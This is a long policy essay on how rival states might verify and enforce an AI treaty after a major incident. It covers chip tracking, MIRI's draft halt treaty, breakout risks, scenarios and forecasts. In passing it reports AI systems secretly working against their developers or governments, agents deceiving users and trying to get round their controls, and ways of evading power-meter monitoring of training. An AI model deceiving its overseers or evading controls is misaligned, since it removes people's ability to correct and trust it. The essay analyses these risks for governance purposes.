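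Satellite images can reveal a large data centre about as easily as a missile silo, but not what it is computing. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. A treaty that limited the number of chips might repeat that mistake, because developers could still gain capability through better training methods. Mauricio Baker nevertheless concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that governments could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, provided they prepare well in advance. His conclusion applies mainly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

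AI also has civilian uses that warheads do not, so restricting it could disrupt services such as hospitals in a way that dismantling missiles did not. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have military uses but are not weapons themselves. The NPT offers a partial answer because it had to deal with civilian nuclear power. Countries that gave up the bomb kept the right to build reactors and accepted inspections of them. A similar bargain for AI would be harder to design because the same model can write a school timetable and attack a computer network.

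SALT I took thirty months to negotiate, and the missile silos it counted were still there when the talks ended. AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so a limit based on the models available when talks began might cover the wrong ones by the time negotiators agreed on it.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, so the test ban signed in Moscow bound the people who ran the tests. AI models belong to private companies, which have shareholders and trade secrets, and similar concerns about secrecy helped block inspections for biological weapons. Private ownership does not necessarily rule out a treaty, however, since international inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

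Much of the disagreement is about which part of the history to copy. Horowitz, who had compared AI to electricity, proposed with Paul Scharre in 2021 that countries adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous military systems. Rules on how ships and drones behave near each other don't require either side to count weapons, and each side can see whether the other obeys them. The US–China incident channel is a modest step of the same kind.

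The test ban suggests a slightly more ambitious bargain. After the four-country blackout, rivals might ban actions that the victims can detect, such as letting an AI agent operate inside another country's power grid, without restricting training. Companies could then keep building stronger models, as the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground.

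## What a settlement would contain and what would keep it in place

Rival states could agree to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids, which would be a fairly modest agreement. They could start with something easier, such as warning each other about incidents, or attempt something much harder, such as stopping the development of stronger models. The more a term restricts, the more each government has to disclose and the more checking it has to accept from people it distrusts.

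| Term | What each party discloses | Who checks | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The model involved, what it could reach and where other copies run | Nobody routinely | Harm reaches another country, or an insider talks, before any warning arrives |
| Shared testing methods | Test procedures and summaries of results | Each country's AI institute repeats the tests | Other testers cannot reproduce the results |
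| Agreed prohibitions | Very little | The likely victims | Someone traces an attack to the party responsible |
| Licensing | Plans, training data and test results for each large model | National regulators, perhaps with foreign inspectors | A model appears that nobody licensed |
| Limits on training compute | The number, location and use of AI chips | A joint inspectorate and rival intelligence agencies | Missing chips, unexplained power use, or a model too capable for its declared training |
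| Verified halt | Everything above, plus the work of leading researchers | Inspectors based at data centres | Any large training run or new training method |

Incident notification and shared testing could begin within months because neither slows anyone's AI development, but both are easy to evade. A government could keep quiet about an incident that did no damage abroad, and a developer that knows what a test contains can train its model to pass it.

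Prohibitions also require few resources. Washington and Beijing could promise, for instance, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The promise would need no inspectors, but the victim of an attack would have to prove who was behind it.

Licensing lets officials stop a model before it does harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how far a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. The paper cautions that a government may be able to prove that a model passed a test without knowing whether the test measures the real danger. A limit on compute has the same weakness, though compute is easy to define and count.

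Governments would have almost nothing to build on. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI risks in May 2024, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

### A draft treaty for a halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, published a full draft of the most demanding kind of settlement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not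 exist yet.

The rules for training a new model depend on how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the training takes:

- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this much in a week.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, the developer has to open its code and data to review and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
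- **Above 10^24**, training is banned. This is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

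Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. Governments would have to register these chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Private owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them.

An executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would oversee a technical body that runs the inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year. The United States demanded the same number in the 1960 test ban talks, and the Soviet Union refused.

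The council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and the draft's enforcement article. Under that article, a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its reasons, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action only afterwards.

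This might restrain a small country outside the treaty, but it would resemble, between Washington and Beijing, the mutual threats of sabotage that Barnett and Scher themselves rate as carrying a high risk of war. Regular inspections would at least give each side better information before it acted.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower route. The two countries would start with declarations and secure communication channels, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A disaster could speed this up. MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda suggests that governments might agree on a short pause after a warning shot and use the time to prepare a lasting halt.

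### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors would need to know whether declared chips are being used as their owners claim and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mostly on chips in known facilities. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

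Newly made chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors would need to watch ASML, TSMC and the three companies that make high-speed memory for AI chips. They could then follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. China is building its own supply chain, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is still too large and complex to hide.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI searched public records and satellite images for large sites only, and located buildings holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but 10,000 hidden chips would be only one in every 2,000 of the world's total.

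Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. By a 2023 estimate, there were about 500 data centres of that size worldwide, fewer than the roughly 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. A determined government could power a site without using the electricity grid, since some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts.

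Inspectors could start work immediately at a declared site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits, in which inspectors take sample chips apart and look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

Instruments could monitor data centres between visits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can detect when a data centre declared to be running only finished models is training a new one. The best evasion method the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to get the same result. The finding applies to training in which the chips work in step, so developers might look for training methods that avoid this.

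Security features built into chips could eventually report what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues think that, until researchers make substantial progress, governments could get round both these features and external devices attached to chips.

Whistleblowing, staff interviews and espionage need much less preparation. They work best against large projects, because each person who knows the secret may reveal it. MIRI's draft would have governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would bar the use of confidentiality agreements to silence them. An engineer at a secret military site would still take an enormous risk by speaking out.

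Governments could practise on a smaller problem first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking what happens to exported American chips, for example through video inspections or by asking a buyer at short notice to return some of them. Such checks would only detect a breach, and someone would still have to respond to it.

On this evidence, governments could probably soon check compliance with a limit on very large training runs, because these need big buildings and many staff. Nobody has shown that governments could reliably police secret clusters of a thousand chips.

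### Why the speed of detection matters

The earlier example of two rival states gives a rough idea of how quickly inspectors need to find a breach. Before the shock, the two governments estimated that mutual restraint was worth R = −1 a year to each state, racing alone T = 4, and mutual racing P = −10. Suppose one state breaches the settlement, the other discovers this after n years, and both then race permanently. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's result compared with this year's.

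A state that cheats gets T for n years and P in every later year, instead of R throughout. It does better to keep the agreement if:

d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 5/14, which gives the earlier figure of 36% if inspectors find a breach within a year. If they take four years, d has to be about 0.77, because the punishment comes later and the cheat keeps its lead for longer.

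The formula assumes that the victim can still respond when it discovers the cheating. In that case, detection within four years may be quick enough, since most governments probably care about next year at least 77% as much as this one. Detection must be faster if the cheat could gain a permanent lead while hidden. Suppose there is a 15% chance of this in each hidden year, and that a cheat with such a lead keeps collecting 4 a year. A government that cares about next year 90% as much as this one (d = 0.9) should replace d in the formula with 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. It would keep the agreement if it expected inspectors to catch it within three years, but cheat if it expected to stay hidden for four.

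The time available to inspectors also depends on the size of the hidden site. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the draft's limit. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years and 10,000 would need about four months. Smaller sites are harder to find, but training takes longer there, which gives whistleblowers and spies more time to expose them.

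### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms gradually take this advantage away. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations today and the cap is 10^24, a developer could build that model legally after about 4.2 years (log(100)/log(3)). The faster rates in the table are hypothetical.

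| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a hundredfold gap | Total fall over three years | Time until 1,000 chips can do the work of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 216 times | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 4,096 times | 10 months |

Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. AI systems that help with research could also raise the yearly rate of progress.

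The draft provides for a general review every three years, which would be too slow at any of these rates. It therefore lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an urgent case. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A government whose companies were about to benefit from the previous, higher limits would have good reason to do so.

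The parties could agree instead that the cap falls by a factor of three every year unless both vote to stop it. The government that wants looser limits would then have to persuade the other. But a cap that starts at 10^24 would reach 10^22 in just over four years, and 16 chips can do that much training in a week, so inspectors would have to watch small companies and university departments. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the falling cap would also ban harmless work.

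A limit based on what a model can do would be more accurate. Regulators could adjust it to the measured danger, as they do with a bank's capital surcharge. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and by the time testers find that a model is dangerous, it already exists.

MIRI's draft is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. Governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as research on faster AI chips. They would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so governments may be able to keep track of them. A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The draft's defenders call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue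 that without them even home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

### How a settlement could break down

A government might openly break out of the agreement. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models, but that would also make breakout quick. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If its government expelled the inspectors, the draft's dispute procedure would give it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The other parties might then have a week left to respond, although a real training run would probably take longer.

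Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but would also shut down useful services. Scher and colleagues mention that each country could instead install a switch in the other's data centres that permanently disables the chips. That would be a strong deterrent, but few governments would want a rival to be able to turn off systems their hospitals and banks rely on.

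A party could also leave legally. The draft requires it to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. A great power seems unlikely to give up or disable its clusters. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and it was far weaker than China or the United States.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond within that time. A shorter notice period helps them respond to an outsider but gives them less warning when a member leaves to race.

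New entrants would threaten a bargain between Washington and Beijing even if both kept it. Scher and colleagues think the next developer outside the two countries would probably catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. Under their draft, members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries that stayed out, so joining would be the easiest way to get a large data centre. The ban would work only while a few companies control the supply. Taiwan's status would complicate any treaty with China that covers TSMC's factories. There is a precedent in Taiwan's acceptance of IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

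Fear may fade as well. The two governments' estimates after the shock implied that they would not benefit from cheating, even if nobody ever noticed. If years pass without another incident and governments return to their earlier estimates, cheating becomes worthwhile again and the agreement depends on inspectors. A working treaty may cause this by preventing the incidents that would remind governments why they signed it.

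Unequal benefits make cheating more tempting for some countries than for others. When inspectors take four years to find a breach, a state that values a lead at 15 instead of 10 must give next year a weight of 0.85, up from 0.77, to keep complying. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would have to give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Most other countries would have to open their data centres without a vote on the council. Cheap access to permitted models might persuade some of them to join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised the benefits of civilian nuclear power.

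### Concentrated power and lost progress

The main objection to such a regime is that it would give too much power to too few people. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could decide who may train a large model anywhere in the world, and officials would track what researchers work on. An authoritarian government could use the same records to find dissidents or to favour companies it controls. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying even milder rules could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips, and require several parties to agree before anyone uses a monitoring system to shut chips down.

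Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI adds that the danger of lasting authoritarian rule is relatively low if countries build the controls together, and greater if one country already has a decisive lead.

This reply is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible would be accepting an increase in state power to prevent another increase that they consider imaginary. The objection is weaker against notification, shared testing or a ban on attacking power grids, because these require neither a register of chips nor surveillance of researchers.

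A halt would also delay useful inventions, and some people would die of diseases that a better model might have helped to cure. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other specific uses, and today's models would stay available. These provisions would keep some of the benefit, but nobody can say how much, because a more capable general model might be better at medicine than one trained only for it.

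Governments could reduce this drawback by agreeing in advance when to raise the cap. Finke examined treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, but its supporters suggest conditions such as several years of success in controlling AI systems.

Finke would set a fixed period for the first limits and create an organisation to work out during that time when it would be safe to relax them. Experts might judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments could disagree with them about which risks matter most. Companies that expected the limits to end would spend the final months preparing to race and lobby against renewal. Governments could also keep extending the period, as Britain did with its temporary terrorism law.

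## What analysts forecast, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody knows how likely rival governments are to reach any of these settlements after a major AI incident, but several groups have tried to forecast parts of the process. Some have written scenarios, which are stories about a possible future. A scenario can raise a question that planners had overlooked, such as who would vote on switching a model off. It can't show how likely the story is, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. Surveys show what a group of experts believes and where its members disagree, but the results depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Numerical probabilities are the easiest to check, but this takes many forecasts, because a single probability for a single event is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 20% chance each, about 20 should happen.

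### Scenarios of a crisis

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It has five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Rodriguez and Cox say its millions of readers include the US vice president, JD Vance.

In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its safety team finds signs that its newest model is secretly working against the company. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a joint committee with OpenBrain's managers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

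In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers find enough evidence to shut the model off. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close five other American companies' projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a deal in December 2027. Their engineers think they could verify one, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, so they make no deal. The two countries' AI systems later negotiate a treaty, which the governments sign the following summer. The Chinese system secretly betrays its own government during the negotiations. In the race ending, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, OpenBrain carries on with a stronger model and people eventually lose control.

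The AI Futures Project recommends neither ending of its story. Nobody has died when the memo leaks, so the story depicts a warning shot and is little help in predicting how governments would behave after a mass-casualty event.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan it does recommend. In the plan, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give this plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply roughly a 2% to 8% chance that such a deal is made and lasts ten years without serious impairment. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts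 the chance that a secret project would defeat the agreement undetected at only about 10%. The plan's supporters therefore worry much more about governments abandoning the deal than about hidden data centres.

Friedman objects mainly that the plan doesn't solve the bargaining problem. The plan would attract China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

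Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, expects no single trigger for catastrophe. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), AI agents regularly make mistakes and sometimes deceive their users, and a few of these failures kill people, but each is too small to justify drastic action. Several developers stay within six months of each other, and everyone blames somebody else for the race. Eventually a war, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power or a rogue AI does irreversible harm. Hobbhahn considers this the typical way things would go wrong, though he thinks AI could also turn out very well. If he is right about the path to catastrophe, waiting for a major incident to make stronger policy possible would be a mistake, because the first one big enough to do so might itself do irreversible harm.

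Stuart Russell's forecast is much less detailed. He predicted that people would say "shut it down" after a Chernobyl-scale disaster and that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted, Computer Weekly reported. He was urging governments to act before such a disaster, and he did not say what a rival would do while a country shut down its AI systems.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, held a two-day workshop. One group imagined that terrorists used an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and that governments then agreed to ban very large training runs. Of the scenarios analysts have written, this is the closest to the hopeful sequence of shock, emergency and settlement.

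| Scenario | Trigger | What governments do | What companies do | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending | Leaked memo | Join the developer's management and shut rival projects | Rivals accept a merger in return for a share of control | A treaty, then a world government under US control |
| Race ending | The same memo | Join the developer's management | Keep building stronger models | People lose control |
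| Verified slowdown | Growing alarm among leaders | Agree on limits and inspections | Develop slowly under supervision | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| Chaos | Many small failures | Pass weak rules and have no emergency plan | Race and blame each other | One of several catastrophes |
| Public shutdown | Chernobyl-scale disaster | Not described | Lose their investment | AI development stops |
| Treaty after blackmail | AI-run blackmail campaign | Ban very large training runs | Too few to escape control | A pause that still holds in 2030 |

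The blackmail story depends on China being at least five years behind and joining the treaty to regain access to chips. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that China has spent the year closing the gap and building a rival governance body, so it would probably ask for much more to join today.

### Ordinary regulation or a faster race

Many analysts expect something less dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, think it will take decades to spread through the economy, which would give regulators and courts time to adapt. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends near-term rules that focus on serious and irreversible harms and slow the spread of AI as little as possible. One of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a new AI winter, a long period of little progress.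 If any of these views is right, the four-country blackout might lead to lawsuits and better standards for grid software, and rival states would have little reason to negotiate a halt.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite possibility, in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. Better AI adds to the automated workforce, but further improvements become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

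If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The hypothetical 18-week policy window would then cover more than three years of progress at today's pace, so a law could be out of date before it passed. Shortages of computing power or data might prevent this acceleration, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence arrives.

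Such a speed-up would also worsen the commitment problem between rivals, because a small lead could quickly become decisive. Many people already think the United States has to race, though AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) disputes this.

### What expert panels believe

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing what others think. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the study online in January and February 2025 with 24 US experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers reason to prevent a catastrophe.

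The panel thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising categories. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The experts reached no clear verdict on whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest working through states and industry instead, and protecting researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws.

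These ratings combine how well a measure would work with how likely it is to pass. An expert might think mandatory audits would work very well but have no chance of passing. A disaster could change that chance without changing how well audits work, so the panel's ranking is a better guide to normal times than to the month after a major incident.

A larger Delphi study surveyed 272 experts about the risks themselves. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on the present course, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest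 potential for catastrophe* (2026).

These answers are hard to combine into one probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several, so the combined chance could be much lower.

### Probabilities of incidents, rules and treaties

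The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked more precise questions. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The whole panel includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, but the institute's summary does not report how many people answered this round.

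The Metaculus workshop of 2023 had about 20 participants, and only five or six of them answered each question on average.

| Event | Forecast made | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 | 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 2026 | Experts and superforecasters 50% |
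| The US limits the compute allowed in training runs by 2025 | 2023 | 10%, or 30% after a "moderate AI catastrophe" |
| The US and China sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 2023 | 16% |
| Three of the largest AI laboratories jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 2023 | 50% |

The forecasters in the 2026 survey most often expected harm from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, as in the blackout case. Assuming such an event happens by 2050, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% implies about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

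The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast is hard to reconcile with the MIT study's. The Institute's experts should have given the higher probability, because their threshold was fifty deaths and MIT's was a million. Yet the MIT panel gave the higher one, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from one kind of risk alone within about the same period. The MIT definition also includes intangible harm, and the two panels had different members, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on either figure.

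Wording can also distort the answers. The institute often asks people to assume slow or rapid progress in AI. A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, objected that in an earlier survey even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI.

Only the forecast about compute limits estimates how an incident would change the chance of a new rule. Its participants thought a "moderate catastrophe" would triple that chance but still leave it below 50%. They set a very low bar for such a catastrophe, counting any disaster that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the Security Council to express public concern. No known published forecast gives the probability of a US–China agreement after a major AI incident, though forecasting platforms could easily ask for one.

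### How a chain of estimates works

Without such a forecast, an analyst can divide the path from incident to agreement into steps and estimate each one. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that investigators clearly establish who or what caused the incident. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that the country most involved passes a binding national law. If both happen, there is a 0.3 chance that rivals reach a verified agreement. All three numbers are invented. The chance of completing the whole path is:

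0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09

| Step changed | Lower by 0.2 | Higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution (0.6) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Binding national law (0.5) | 0.054 | 0.126 |
| Verified agreement (0.3) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.012 | 0.28 |

The overall estimate is most sensitive to the probability of the least likely step, negotiations between rivals, so an analyst who can research only one step should probably choose that one. Analysts who disagree modestly about all three steps can reach overall estimates as far apart as about 1% and 28%.

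Each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. An analyst who uses the general chance of a US–China agreement for the last step will underestimate the chance of the whole path. Adding a step can also make the estimate too low if it counts the same obstacle twice. Including a 0.7 chance that inspectors are ready in time lowers the result to 0.063, but the analyst may already have considered inspectors when choosing 0.3 for a verified agreement.

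The 0.09 also leaves out other ways of reaching an agreement. Two presidents might make a deal before any legislature acts. Governments might also agree without knowing the cause, as they did on the ozone layer. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 0.1 when the cause is clear but no law passes, and 0.05 when the cause stays unclear. The total becomes:

0.09 + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.14

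More than a third of the total now comes from paths that the original chain ignored.

### How earlier forecasts fared in 2026

The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 allow a small test of forecasts made before that July. RAND's panel has been right so far, since Congress has still not passed a comprehensive safety law. But the forecast covered five to ten years, and Congress could still prove it wrong in a single session.

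*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario and so is not a neutral judge, claims in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it foresaw the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the fight over Anthropic's Fable model. Congress investigated, as in the scenario. Unlike in the scenario, the companies disclosed most of the incidents themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own training, and no official joined their management. The US–China dialogue imposes no limits, so the scenario's prediction that the two governments would fail to agree on real ones is still untested.

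Hobbhahn was right that agents would regularly try to get round their controls and that no single failure would lead to drastic legislation. He also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. The short pauses of 2026 count against this forecast, but he was writing about a later stage, when companies would have much more to gain from winning.

Whether a forecast proves right can depend on the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed two days before the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. The withdrawal did not count as restricting a release, which was what the survey asked about, because the models were already public. A forecaster who correctly expected a government to act soon against a frontier model would still have got the survey's question wrong.

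The 2023 workshop estimated only a 15% chance that reporting large training runs would become compulsory by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting that October, without a disaster to prompt it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast did not cover whether such a rule would last.

None of this is strong evidence of what would follow a catastrophe, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an optimist thinks a major incident would have an 80% chance of leading to a binding federal law, and a sceptic thinks 20%. After a small incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the optimist puts the chance of such a law within five months at 15%, and the sceptic puts it at 5%. No law passed, an outcome the optimist thought 85% likely and the sceptic 95%. A reader who first thought the two views equally likely would now give the optimist's view about a 47% chance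 of being right, and would lower the estimated chance of a law after a major incident only from 50% to 48%. If a major incident did lead to such a law, the reader's confidence in the optimist's view would rise from 47% to about 78%.
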